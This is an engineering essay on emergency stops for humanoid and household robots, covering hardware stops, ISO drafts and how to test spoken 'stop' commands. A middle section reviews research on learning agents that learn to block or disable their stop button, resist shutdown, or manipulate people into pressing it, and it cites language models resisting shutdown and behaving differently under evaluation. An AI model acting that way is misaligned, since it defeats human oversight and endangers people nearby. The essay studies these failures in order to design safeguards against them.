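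Clear space protects people without relying on any part of the robot. A 1.8-metre humanoid that walks at 1 metre per second, takes 1.3 seconds to stop and then falls forward needs about 3.1 metres in front of it, and more if its arms are stretched out. A factory can provide that much space, but most kitchens can't, and a robot that helps someone out of bed has to be within reach of them. For a household robot, a wide, heavy base on wheels is often best because it makes cutting the power safe. The designer still has to check that the robot won't tip over with an arm extended or roll down a ramp.

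### The two stops on the NimbRo robot

A stable base lets designers offer two different emergency stops, as on a robot built at the University of Bonn. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes the robot, through which a distant operator can see, talk and handle objects. It has two arms, a head on a third arm and a four-wheeled base. It weighs about 140 kilograms, more than twice as much as Digit, but it doesn't have to balance.

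A wireless button triggers the first stop, which the team calls the software stop. The two main arms hold their position in teach mode, where a person can move them by pressing a button on the arm. The head stays where it is, and the base loses power so that someone can push the robot away. This stop suits a robot that is working properly but has trapped someone, because helpers can free the person without pushing against the motors. However, it depends on working arm controllers.

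The second stop is a button on the robot that cuts the battery power, shutting down all the motors, the sensors and the control computer. The operator's station uses the same model of arm, and mechanical brakes hold every joint there when the power is cut, so the robot's arms should lock too. This stop doesn't depend on software, but it could leave a trapped person held in a locked arm.

Shutting down the computer also prevents an unexpected restart, because the robot can't start again with the battery disconnected. To keep the robot going during a competition, the team fitted a watchdog that restarts the control computer if it hangs, which happened once during testing. The robot then resumes operation in less than a minute, and a bystander who saw it freeze and assumed it was off could be standing beside it.

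With two stops, people have to choose between them in an emergency, when they have the least time to think. A trained crew can learn which button to use. In a home, it would be safer to have one emergency stop that cuts the power and a clearly marked lever that releases the arms afterwards.

### The draft standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers robots with two or four legs and robots that balance on wheels. By June 2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage, when national standards bodies comment on the text. A second part will cover installing these robots in a workplace.

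The standard will leave out many of the robots in this discussion. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it won't cover household robots, for which ISO points to ISO 13482. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, such as some humanoids at trade fairs.

Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the US trade group A3, gave the timetable for an ISO safety standard for humanoid robots in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries aim to publish the standard around May 2028. Until then, makers have to adapt standards written for machines that are safe without power.

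Participants have struggled to agree on what a humanoid is. Franklin says the robots vary too much in their number of arms and legs and their use of wheels to be defined by shape, and Prather's group suggested dropping the word. Defining the robots by their need for active balance avoids that argument and identifies the hazard more precisely.

They also have to decide how much to prescribe. Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who chairs the ISO working group, told MIT Technology Review that the group wants to standardise the goal and leave the method to the designer. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports the same concern from a participating supplier. Flexibility makes sense while designs are changing quickly, but a goal such as "reach a stable state" is of little use unless the standard specifies which faults the robot must withstand while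 doing so. A Chinese standard described by Robotics and Automation News (2026) shows the difficulty. It requires a robot that loses its control connection to default to a safe state, such as freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms, but a humanoid that froze in the middle of a step would fall.

People in the industry disagree most openly about the red stop button. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics and a member of the US group that advises ISO, argues that cutting power to a walking humanoid may make matters worse. He wants to move beyond "binary hardware stops" to systems that slow, reroute or pause the robot depending on the situation. According to Tech Briefs (2025), Melonee Wise, then chief product officer at Agility, complained at a trade show that year that humanoids lacked even a basic red button to stop them.

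Bivans is right about working robots, and a system that slows down early would make emergency stops rarer. But his approach needs working sensors and software to judge the situation, so it can't replace an emergency stop when those have failed. In those cases, a humanoid still needs a way to cut its power that doesn't depend on its software, and enough space around it to fall.

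## Check whether a learning robot has reason to avoid being stopped

A robot that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid being stopped, and a wiring diagram won't show this. In training, its program receives a number called a reward after each action and adjusts the robot's behaviour to collect more. A robot that gets a point for each box it moves gets nothing while it stands still. If it happens to park in front of its stop button, nobody can reach the button, so the work goes on for longer and the robot collects more points. Training then makes it more likely to park there again, even if it has no fear of being switched off and no idea what the button does.

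A person shouting "stop" may not be able to tell a robot that has learned to avoid being stopped from one that can't hear. If the robot can't hear, the command gets lost somewhere between the microphone and the motors, and a better recogniser or a separate circuit may fix that. A robot that has learned to avoid stops may have a fully working stop path but keep commands from reaching it, by staying out of earshot or getting between a person and the button. A designer can look for this by training two copies of the robot, stopping only one during training, and comparing how close each later stays to people and buttons, since a hearing fault would not make the copies move differently.

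No incident in the fault list is known to involve learned avoidance. Even the robot that kicked the remote out of an engineer's hand could have done so by accident.

### How stopping a robot can bias what it learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, which trains by reward. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward for the trip. Trips outside therefore bring an average reward of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although fetching boxes is the more important job. A household robot that people often stop in the kitchen could learn to avoid the kitchen in the same way.

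Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is likely to introduce a bias too. The warehouse robot would then learn only from dry days. If people stopped a household robot whenever it was about to knock over a glass, deleting those records would remove much of its evidence about which movements endanger glasses.

They instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in who chooses the robot's actions. The task and its rewards stay the same, but the robot follows an imposed rule, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. A learning method is "safely interruptible" if, despite the interruptions, the robot's own choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

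A small example from the paper shows how a learning method can fail this test. A robot can stay in one room and earn 0.9 per step, or go to a second room and earn 1 per step. In the second room, people halt it half the time, and a halted step earns 0. Each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier, so staying in the first room is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + …, or 1.8. Going to the second room would be worth 2 without the halts. With them, it is worth at most 1.75, made up of 1 for the first step, 0.25 for the second, and at most 0.5 for all later steps. A robot that counts the halts as part of the task will therefore stay in the first room.

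Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning methods, handle this case differently. Both keep a table that estimates what each action is worth in each situation, including later rewards. After every step, they move the estimate for the latest action towards a target:

Q-learning: target = reward + 0.5 × the highest estimate among the possible next actions

Sarsa: target = reward + 0.5 × the estimate for the next action the robot actually takes

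Suppose continuing in the second room is worth 2, while a forced halt is worth 1, because the robot earns nothing for one step and then resumes. The Q-learning target for entering the room is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, whether or not anyone halts the robot, because the formula uses the best next action even when people force a different one. The Sarsa target is also 2 when nobody intervenes, but 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 when someone does. If people halt the robot half the time, the Sarsa target averages 1.75, which is less than 1.8, so the Sarsa robot learns to avoid the room where people stop it.

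Orseau and Armstrong correct this by changing how Sarsa calculates its target. When someone interrupts the robot, their modified version uses an action drawn from the robot's own rule instead of the forced action. They also prove that even an idealised agent, able to learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent machine would necessarily resist shutdown.

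Their proofs require the robot to sometimes ignore the button while it is learning, because if people always stop it at the same point, it never finds out what lies beyond that point. Under one of the paper's schedules, with its constant set to 1, the robot ignores 10% of interruptions in a situation it has met 100 times and 1% in one it has met 10,000 times. A smaller constant reduces these percentages but slows the robot's exploration. ISO requires an emergency stop to work at all times, so the designer has to keep it outside this scheme, where the proofs don't cover it.

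The learning method matters too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes small test worlds for learning programs, lists policy-gradient methods and Sarsa as not safely interruptible without modification. Engineers often use policy-gradient methods to train walking robots. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether such methods could all be modified easily, so a maker who uses one can't rely on their result for Q-learning.

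### When a stop command counts as evidence

A robot that plans ahead could work out that avoiding a stop would help it finish its task, even if nobody had ever stopped it. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, suggests giving the robot the aim of doing what is best for the person, while leaving it uncertain about what that is. A stop command is then evidence that the robot's plan was bad.

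In their game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Saying that the robot "prefers" an option means only that its program calculates a higher expected value for it. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and switching off is worth 0. Then:

Acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

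Letting a perfectly informed person decide: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is worth 3 more because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this aim always does better by waiting for a perfectly rational person's decision, as long as it thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

People make mistakes, however, and recognisers mishear them. If the decision that reaches the robot is wrong with probability *e*, waiting is worth

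0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.3 × *e* × (−10) = 7 − 10*e*

Once *e* exceeds 0.3, the expected value of waiting falls below 4 and the robot prefers to act without waiting. This limit equals the robot's estimate of the chance that its action is bad. The two are equal whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size and the robot thinks its action is more likely to be good than bad. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan therefore prefers to act without waiting if more than 1% of the decisions it hears are wrong.

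Suppose the robot treats silence as permission, misses a spoken "stop" with probability *m*, and hears "stop" with probability *f* when the person approves of the action. Waiting is then worth 7 − 3*m* − 7*f*.

| Misses | False stops | Value of waiting | What the robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 7 | Waiting |
| 30% | 30% | 4 | Neither |
| 100% | 0% | 4 | Neither |
| 60% | 20% | 3.8 | Acting at once |
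| 0% | 50% | 3.5 | Acting at once |

Misses alone never make waiting worse than acting, because a robot that misses the command does what it would have done anyway. False stops give it a reason to bypass the person. A more lenient recogniser produces more false stops, so it may weaken this robot's reason to listen. In the example, false stops alone would have to affect 43% of approved actions before acting became better than waiting, which is too many for a usable robot. For the robot that is 99% sure, the limit is about 1%, which a recogniser in a noisy kitchen could exceed.

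The robot may also discount a command because of who gave it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. That makes sense for a car in traffic, but in a home the same reasoning could lead a robot to ignore a frightened child or a person with dementia while it is crushing their arm. An emergency stop has to work for anyone, so its effect can't depend on the robot's estimate of the user's reliability.

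### Assumptions behind the off-switch result

The result depends on the robot already aiming to serve the person's interests. A robot that only earns points for moving boxes does not treat "stop" as information about what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls giving a robot that aim a difficult open problem, and proposes a method that, according to the paper, can make a robot with any goal accept shutdown.

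The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove this assumption and find that a robot may do better by bypassing the person, even if the person is perfectly rational. In their example, a software assistant has to delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code was written for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. New code is worth +5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer.

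If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. A robot and a person in a kitchen often have different information too. For example, the robot may measure a pan's temperature while the person sees a child behind it. Garber and colleagues also show that the assistant can defer less when the person has more information, or when the person and the assistant can exchange a limited amount. A one-word command carries little information, so adding a voice channel doesn't guarantee a more obedient robot.

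Waiting must also do no harm, which is unrealistic if the pan is boiling over. The off switch must be the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that whether a robot defers depends on those sources and on how well it judges its own uncertainty.

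*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too sure has less incentive to let an irrational person switch it off, while one that is too unsure asks so often that it is of little use. A designer therefore can't fix the incentive problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

### The problem of corrigibility

A robot that stops on command could still be uncooperative in other ways. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to stop it and anything it builds. For example, a corrigible household robot would tell its owner if its microphone failed.

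Soares and colleagues tried to write a goal that produces this behaviour. Suppose the robot receives a reward for shutting down after someone presses its button. If the reward is too small, the robot does better by preventing the press. If it is too large, the robot does better by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving dangerously. They therefore tried utility indifference, which adjusts the reward so that the robot expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button.

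This compensation removes the simplest incentives but creates stranger ones. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5 on average. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the compensation for a press, which equals the reward the robot expects when nobody presses the button, rises to 10. An indifferent robot also won't give up any reward, however small, to make the machines it controls obey a stop command. If it wrote new software for a lift or a second robot, it would leave out the stop function whenever that saved effort.

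They also consider penalties for blocking the button inadequate, because a capable system could search for forms of interference that the penalties don't cover. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", which is a serious objection to relying on a hard-wired stop alone. But they acknowledge that programming a simple machine to shut down is straightforward, and that the problem arises only when a machine can consider disabling its button, manipulating people or building machines without buttons.

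### Moving the program into a simulated world

Another approach is to hide the interruption from the learning program. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes a system in which pressing the button halts the robot's body and lets a person steer it by remote control. Meanwhile, the program receives images and other sensor data from a simulation of the same room, where a virtual robot continues the task and earns rewards. Because the program never registers a loss of reward, it does not learn to avoid being stopped.

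Riedl and Harrison tested this in a small grid world. The learner earned 10 points for each step on a blue square and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around and sometimes pressed the button, and the learner was then moved away from the blue square. The learner could disable the button by going to the button's square. The learner trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

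| When the person pressed the button | Learner's score | Did it disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | No |
| Only after training | 5,655 | No |
| During training | 9,945 | Yes |
| During training, with the simulated world | 9,967 | No |
| During training, with the simulated world but an abrupt return | 9,758 | No |

The learner disabled the ordinary button even though it used Q-learning, which seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong. It probably did so because the remote control moved it without recording the movements as its own forced actions, so it treated the loss as part of its environment. Q-learning is indifferent to interruptions only if the designer represents them correctly, as forced actions.

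Even with the simulation, the return to the real room matters. In the full version, one copy of the program steers the robot back to work without learning, while the copy in the simulation keeps collecting rewards and learning. When Riedl and Harrison left out this stage, moved the button by one square and removed the penalty for leaving the blue square, the learner disabled the button every time.

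A real kitchen is much harder to simulate than a grid. If the program could distinguish the simulation from the room, or inspect the code that switches its inputs, the method would offer no guarantee. The switch also runs in software, so it could fail if the computer froze. Safe torque off could halt the body independently of the computer, while leaving the computer powered to run the simulation.

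### Whether the button comes too late

In *The "big red button" is too late* (2018), Arnold and Scheutz object to all such work because an emergency button deals with a system that has already gone wrong, and the operator might not press it in time. They propose continually testing the system's decisions in simulated scenarios, so that people can find and correct errors before the system acts on them. The system must not discover the tests or learn from them.

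They are right about the operator, and ideally a simulation would first reveal that a robot has learned to block its stop button. But their tests, like Riedl and Harrison's simulation, have to fool the system. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing how AI models respond to shutdown, notes that models can behave differently when they detect an evaluation. Simulated tests can reduce the number of emergencies, but a robot that has passed them still needs a stop button, partly because the tests do little about a motor drive that fails for the first time in someone's kitchen.

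### Later proposals and doubts

Some researchers would make shutdown the robot's goal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, argue that such a system would shut down rather than do harm if it escaped human control. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) suggests promising the system a shutdown in return for doing some other task reasonably well. Soares and colleagues pointed out that a system that wants to be shut down may manipulate people into switching it off. A robot could, for example, threaten someone to make them press the button. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than it sounds, but it seems unwise to test that on a robot strong enough to injure people.

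The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button whenever it prefers what would happen if nobody pressed it. He proposes agents that have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, and so gain nothing by prolonging their work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines one of the six assumptions, that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A robot could likewise prefer to finish a task in general but to stop when somebody objects. The hard part is training that preference reliably, especially if the robot can find a way to interfere that its designer overlooked.

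Thorstad also argues that a robot may have several goals, including respecting people's wishes, so it won't necessarily resist being switched off just because staying on would help it achieve one of them. He adds that the proposed remedies can make systems much less capable. He is mainly disputing the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so his doubts don't rule out a household robot learning to block its stop button. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, some language models resisted shutdown in some situations, although clearer instructions often reduced or eliminated this.

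### What a hard-wired stop leaves unsolved

Pressing a hard-wired stop button cuts the torque whether the robot's program calculated that waiting was worth 7 or 3.5, and even if a language model would have processed the word "stop" and carried on. But the robot may still have had a reason to avoid the stop before anyone pressed the button.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a hypothetical person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. The AI can still misbehave if it first gains control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. A robot could similarly target the stop button, its cable or the path to it. Fail-safe wiring gives the cable some protection, because cutting the cable stops the robot. The robot could still stand in a doorway to block the path, but this is less useful if the owner carries a wireless stop.

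The designer must also decide what the learning program records after a power cut. If it records a trial that ended early with no further reward, the robot will learn to avoid the places where people stop it, even if the emergency stop works perfectly. The simplest precaution is to finish training before the sale. In Riedl and Harrison's grid world, when the button was introduced only after training, the learner lost 43% of its score and never disabled the button. That protection ends if the maker later retrains the robot on recordings from customers' homes, because those recordings include the stops.

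## Add a spoken stop as a second channel and test it under faults

When a robot already has an emergency stop button that works without its computer, a spoken stop can help in some cases where nobody can reach the button. In the invented example of 100 malfunctions, adding an ordinary voice command to the button raised the success rate from 90% to 93.9%. The gain on a real robot depends on who is near it and how the designer connects the command.

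### Who benefits from a spoken stop

People whose arms are full or trapped can still shout if they have the breath. Xiao and Cossovich point out that a wheelchair-mounted robot arm moves towards its user's body and the user often can't physically intervene.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a prototype robot whose two arms hold patients with little upper-body strength in position for breast X-rays. Because of the radiation, radiographers can't stand beside the patient and hold her during the X-ray, so her voice may be the only control she can use while the robot supports her.

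A spoken stop could also help people who own a wireless button but don't use it. *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that many older people who own alarm pendants don't press them in a real emergency because they don't want to burden others. Some also forget to wear such devices or find them uncomfortable.

A visitor may not know where the stop button is but will probably shout. Other people can hear the shout, so someone next to the button can press it even if the robot doesn't recognise the command. A spoken stop doesn't help someone who can't speak, for example after a stroke or because the robot's arm is pressing on their throat.

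### Keep the network and the language model out of the stop path

The robot should recognise the stop word on board, without relying on the internet. *An Experimental Safety Response Mechanism for an Autonomous Moving Robot* (Kiangala and Wang, 2022) describes a spoken stop for a small factory in which a program on a networked computer sends sound from a microphone to Google's speech recogniser. If the recogniser returns the word "emergency", the program sets one bit in the memory of the Siemens controller that runs the plant, and the controller switches off its outputs. If the computer or the internet connection fails, the spoken command cannot set the bit and the plant keeps running.

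Sending the command to the plant's controller lets one word stop every machine the controller runs. But Kiangala and Wang say a voice command should not be the only emergency stop. They tested the command on a real controller with a simulated factory, and they give no recognition rate. They also assumed that the microphone would pick up a distant voice and suppress noise, which is the hardest part of the job.

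The network between the speech recognizer and the motors can also fail. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) reports that in early tests a robot went out of range just before a stop command arrived, and its motor controller kept carrying out the last command it had received. The researchers recommend a watchdog and suggest discarding old, unprocessed commands. A stop command should never wait behind queued movements. They also thought a physical stop button was unsuited to a mobile robot, so they let the motors run only while an operator held down a button on the remote control.

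The command should bypass any language model as well, since Steinberg and Gal found that such models often acknowledge a stop phrase but carry on. Xiao and Cossovich built their wheelchair arm this way. "Hey Rudi" opens a connection to a cloud language model, but "stop" and "pause" need no wake phrase. Their design also protects privacy, because no sound leaves the laptop until someone says "Hey Rudi".

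The arm halted on all 20 stop commands given by laboratory members. The language model handled 55 of 60 other utterances correctly, but the comparison is biased against the model because 20 of the 60 were deliberately ambiguous or not addressed to the robot. The arm ran only trained routines over a fixed tray. The detector passes its command to the arm's ordinary control software, so a frozen laptop could disable the spoken stop. Xiao and Cossovich report no tests with a fault present.

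### Connect the command to the safety circuit

Stefanakos and colleagues give the strongest reasons for a more direct connection. Radiographers, engineers, computer scientists and legal experts considered what would happen if each step of the MammoBot procedure were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. A "high" hazard has a direct or credible path to patient harm, and a "low" one mainly interrupts the work. These are their results for a request to stop, which the patient or the radiographer can make by voice.

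| What goes wrong | Possible cause | Hazard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't recognise the request | Speech recognition fails | High | Provide several ways to stop, at least one of them safety-rated and independent of the user interface |
| The robot responds too slowly | Speech processing is slow or the system is overloaded | High | Use a high-priority, safety-rated channel with a limit on its response time |
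| Only some of the motors stop | The command goes to the wrong place | High | Check that every motor is disabled, and keep an independent emergency stop |
| The robot stops when nobody asked | The recogniser mishears a word | Low | Use robust keyword detection, and require confirmation before resuming |

These ratings are expert judgements about a design, made without trials, and they don't show how often each failure would happen. But they draw attention to partial stops, which a test on a single arm would miss. If only one of MammoBot's arms stops, the other can keep pushing the patient.

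One of the revised requirements could interfere with stopping, because it lets the robot carry out a radiographer's command only after checking that the patient is ready and her posture is valid. Stop requests must be exempt from these checks, since the patient slipping out of position is a good reason to shout "stop". Another requirement, that pause and stop requests be "non-bypassable", is probably meant to exempt them, but a programmer could overlook the conflict between the two requirements.

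The designer can connect a separate keyword spotter to the protective-stop input of the robot's safety controller. When the spotter detects a stop command, the robot brakes under control and keeps its power, so a misheard word doesn't make it drop its load. If the joints fail to slow, the safety controller cuts the torque. The red button keeps its own circuit, which a fault in the spotter can't affect.

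The designer should still do the safety calculation as if the spoken stop didn't exist. Ding and colleagues left an extra obstacle sensor that could halt their humanoid out of their safety case because they had not established its performance level or independence. If a designer treats a spoken stop the same way, the robot's speed, force and distance from people will already be acceptable without it, and a missed command will remove only an extra chance to stop.

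### Let voice stop the robot but never restart it

The robot should require a deliberate manual reset after every spoken stop. Sangchai and colleagues built the Chulalongkorn arm to resume on the word "okay", so a helper who asks a person under the arm "Are you okay?" could set it moving again.

After any stop, Ding and colleagues also require the operator to clear the area or release the emergency stop button, and then acknowledge the stop on a control panel. Stefanakos and colleagues would have the robot recheck the patient's posture and readiness as well as the planned movement, since all three may have changed during the interruption. A household robot could use a reset button on its body, placed so that the person pressing it can see whether anyone is still in the way.

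The designer also has to make sure the stop word doesn't start some other movement. In Kiangala and Wang's simulated factory, the word "emergency" halts the plant but also sends a mobile robot towards the nearest exit. They assume its route doesn't cross the paths people use. If that assumption were wrong, someone lying in the robot's way who shouted "emergency" could make it drive at them.

Stopping movement should not cancel a call for help either. Meng and colleagues separated the two in software for a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot they adapted to watch over older people. If the robot detects a possible fall, it asks "Are you okay?" and raises an alarm if the person doesn't confirm within 20 to 60 seconds, depending on the evidence. Saying "stop" halts the robot's legs in any mode but leaves the alarm and messages running. Someone who has fallen and fears the robot will step on them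 can therefore stop it without cancelling the call for help.

To end the alarm by voice, a person has to say "reset" twice within 10 seconds. Requiring repetition is sensible because a missed reset only prolongs an alarm. But the robot has no physical stop or reset button, only HELP and OK, and its spoken warning continues after a stop and could drown out a second command. The 105 automated and 25 staged trials didn't cover "stop". Meng and colleagues showed the command working on video, which is evidence that it can work but not of how often it does.

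### What false stops cost

A false stop usually wastes time. If a cleaning robot halts falsely four times a day and its owner needs a minute to walk over and reset it each time, the owner loses about 24 hours a year. In a hospital corridor, a halted robot could also block a bed until someone resets it.

Some false stops will be deliberate. A child may shout "stop" to tease the robot, or a stranger may play a recording in a shop. This is easy if robots obey any voice, and one loudspeaker could halt a whole room of them at once, whereas a prankster has to walk up to each red button. Deliberate false stops are mostly a nuisance if the robot is safe when halted. If stopping is dangerous, for example while the robot is lifting someone, the designer needs to solve that problem anyway, because a real command could come at the same moment.

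The greater danger is that owners will switch the feature off. In the earlier invented example, the robot missed 2% of commands at a lenient threshold, with four false stops a day, and 15% at a strict one, with one false stop a week. Suppose 30% of owners with the lenient setting disable the spoken stop, compared with 2% of those with the strict setting. Over all the robots sold, the share of commands that fail is

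Lenient: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02 ≈ 31%

Strict: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.15 ≈ 17%

The lenient setting works better in the laboratory but worse in people's homes. In this example, the strict setting is better if more than about 15% of owners would disable the lenient one. A maker can find the real percentage by asking owners or, with their consent, checking their robots' settings.

Frequent false stops may also make people reluctant to stop the robot. In the dance studio that Benford and colleagues describe, the watcher who pressed the button as the arm neared the dancer's thigh said "sorry" afterwards, although pressing it was her job. Someone at home who is tired of interruptions may hesitate longer.

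Makers can reduce the disruption from each false stop without making the recogniser stricter. A quick reset helps, as does letting the robot resume its task instead of restarting it. Stefanakos and colleagues recommend filtering out words the recogniser is unsure of, but this also rejects some real commands, and they rate an unrecognised request as a much more serious hazard than an unintended stop.

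### Known voices and repeated commands

A robot that obeys only voices it knows will ignore most strangers and televisions, but it can also reject real commands from its owner or from visitors. In an invented example, the recogniser misses 2% of the owner's commands and the voice check wrongly rejects 5% of the rest, so the owner's miss rate rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. It may rise further in an emergency, because a scream doesn't sound like the calm sentences the robot learned the owner's voice from. Visitors can't stop the robot by voice at all. If they give one in five of the stop commands, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 6.9% + 20%, or about 26%. Someone might also fool the check with a recording of the owner.

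Requiring people to say "stop" twice has a similar effect. If the robot needed two detections within three seconds, four random false detections a day would cause about one false stop in five years. Television dialogue and children's games often repeat words, so the real improvement would be smaller. If the recogniser misses 5% of single words and the misses are independent, it misses at least one of the two words in 9.75% of attempts (1 − 0.95²). The second word and the pause before it also take about 0.7 seconds, during which an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels another 18 centimetres.

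Frightened people tend to repeat themselves anyway. The robot should act on the first "stop" it recognises and treat any repeats as further chances.

### An acceptance test

The acceptance test should show whether the spoken stop works when the robot is malfunctioning. Testers need a clear area, a dummy in place of a person, and a colleague with a hand on the emergency stop button. In each condition below, they start a movement, give the command partway through, then repeat the trial with the button instead.

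| Condition | How to create it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Main computer frozen | Suspend all its programs during a movement; repeat with the processor overloaded | A stop path that shares the computer |
| Network cut | Switch off the router just before the shout | A hidden dependence on a server or a remote link |
| Motors at full load | Move the heaviest permitted load at top speed, then push against a fixed post | Motor noise that hides the word, and slow braking |
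| Robot speaking | Play its longest message, then its alarm, at full volume | A recogniser that stops listening or hears only the robot |
| Strangers shouting | Have people who have never used the robot shout from 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres, some from behind it | Dependence on a familiar voice or a short distance |

When the computer is frozen, a watchdog may halt the robot before anyone shouts, and the tester would then credit the voice command with a stop it didn't cause. In some trials, the tester should therefore disable the watchdog or measure the keyword spotter's output directly. The tester should also combine the conditions, because a computer can freeze while the motors are straining.

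Testers should measure the stop at the motors and ignore the robot's spoken reply. *Athena* (2026), a paper on a tracked rescue robot, gives a useful model. The researchers switched its wireless stop 1,000 times in each of five set-ups, including behind a pillar at 3 metres and through a building wall at 12 metres. They wired the handset to the stop circuit's power output to detect each change, and timed how long the power took to come back on, which measured the radio delay more cleanly. But for a robot near people, the tester has to time the stop itself, from the start of the word until the last joint, wheel or gripper stops moving.

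For each trial, the testers should record the time the robot took to stop, the distance it travelled, the speaker, the position, the noise level and the fault. They also need trials in which nobody speaks, to count the pauses that would have happened anyway. A trial fails if any part of the robot keeps moving beyond the limit, if only some of its motors stop, or if it moves again without a manual reset. Testers should try to restart it by saying "okay", "go" and "reset".

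The time limit depends on how far the designer can let the arm travel. If an arm moves at 0.25 metres per second and may travel 20 centimetres, it must stop within 0.8 seconds of the start of the word in every trial. At its median delay, Xiao and Cossovich's arm would stop in about 0.6 seconds, including 0.4 seconds for the word, which is within the limit. The Chulalongkorn arm would exceed the limit at its average delay of 1.41 seconds, even if that figure already includes the word.

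The tests with a frozen computer and a cut network should come first. A design that needs the computer or network to work will usually fail at the first attempt, and fixing it may change the results of all the other tests. To show that the robot misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 spoken commands, testers need about 3,000 commands without a miss. One hundred people could supply them by shouting six times in each of the five conditions. Each condition would then have only 600 trials, enough to show a miss rate below 0.5% but not below 0.1%. Even if the robot understood all 100 people, up to 3% of the population might still be unable to stop it.

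The maker should test separately for false stops at the same threshold, with ordinary conversation, music and television but no commands to the robot. To support a claim of less than one false stop a week, one robot would have to listen for about three weeks without a false stop, or 21 robots for one day. The maker should repeat the whole test after changing the speech software, microphones, motors or casing, and publish the result for each condition.

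Owners can do a shorter check once a month by saying "stop" during a slow movement, resetting the robot and then pressing the button. Each time it starts, the robot can test its microphone by playing a sound through its loudspeaker. If it doesn't detect the sound, a light should show that the spoken stop is unavailable, and the robot should not move if its user can't reach a button.

The maker should tell users to press the red button if they can reach it, and otherwise to shout "stop", keep shouting and move away if possible. Users shouldn't wait to see whether the first shout works before reaching for the button. The instructions should name the word and the language, list any conditions in which the spoken stop failed its test, and avoid calling it an emergency stop. After a spoken stop, someone should still press the button before touching the robot, because a protective stop can leave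 the motors powered.
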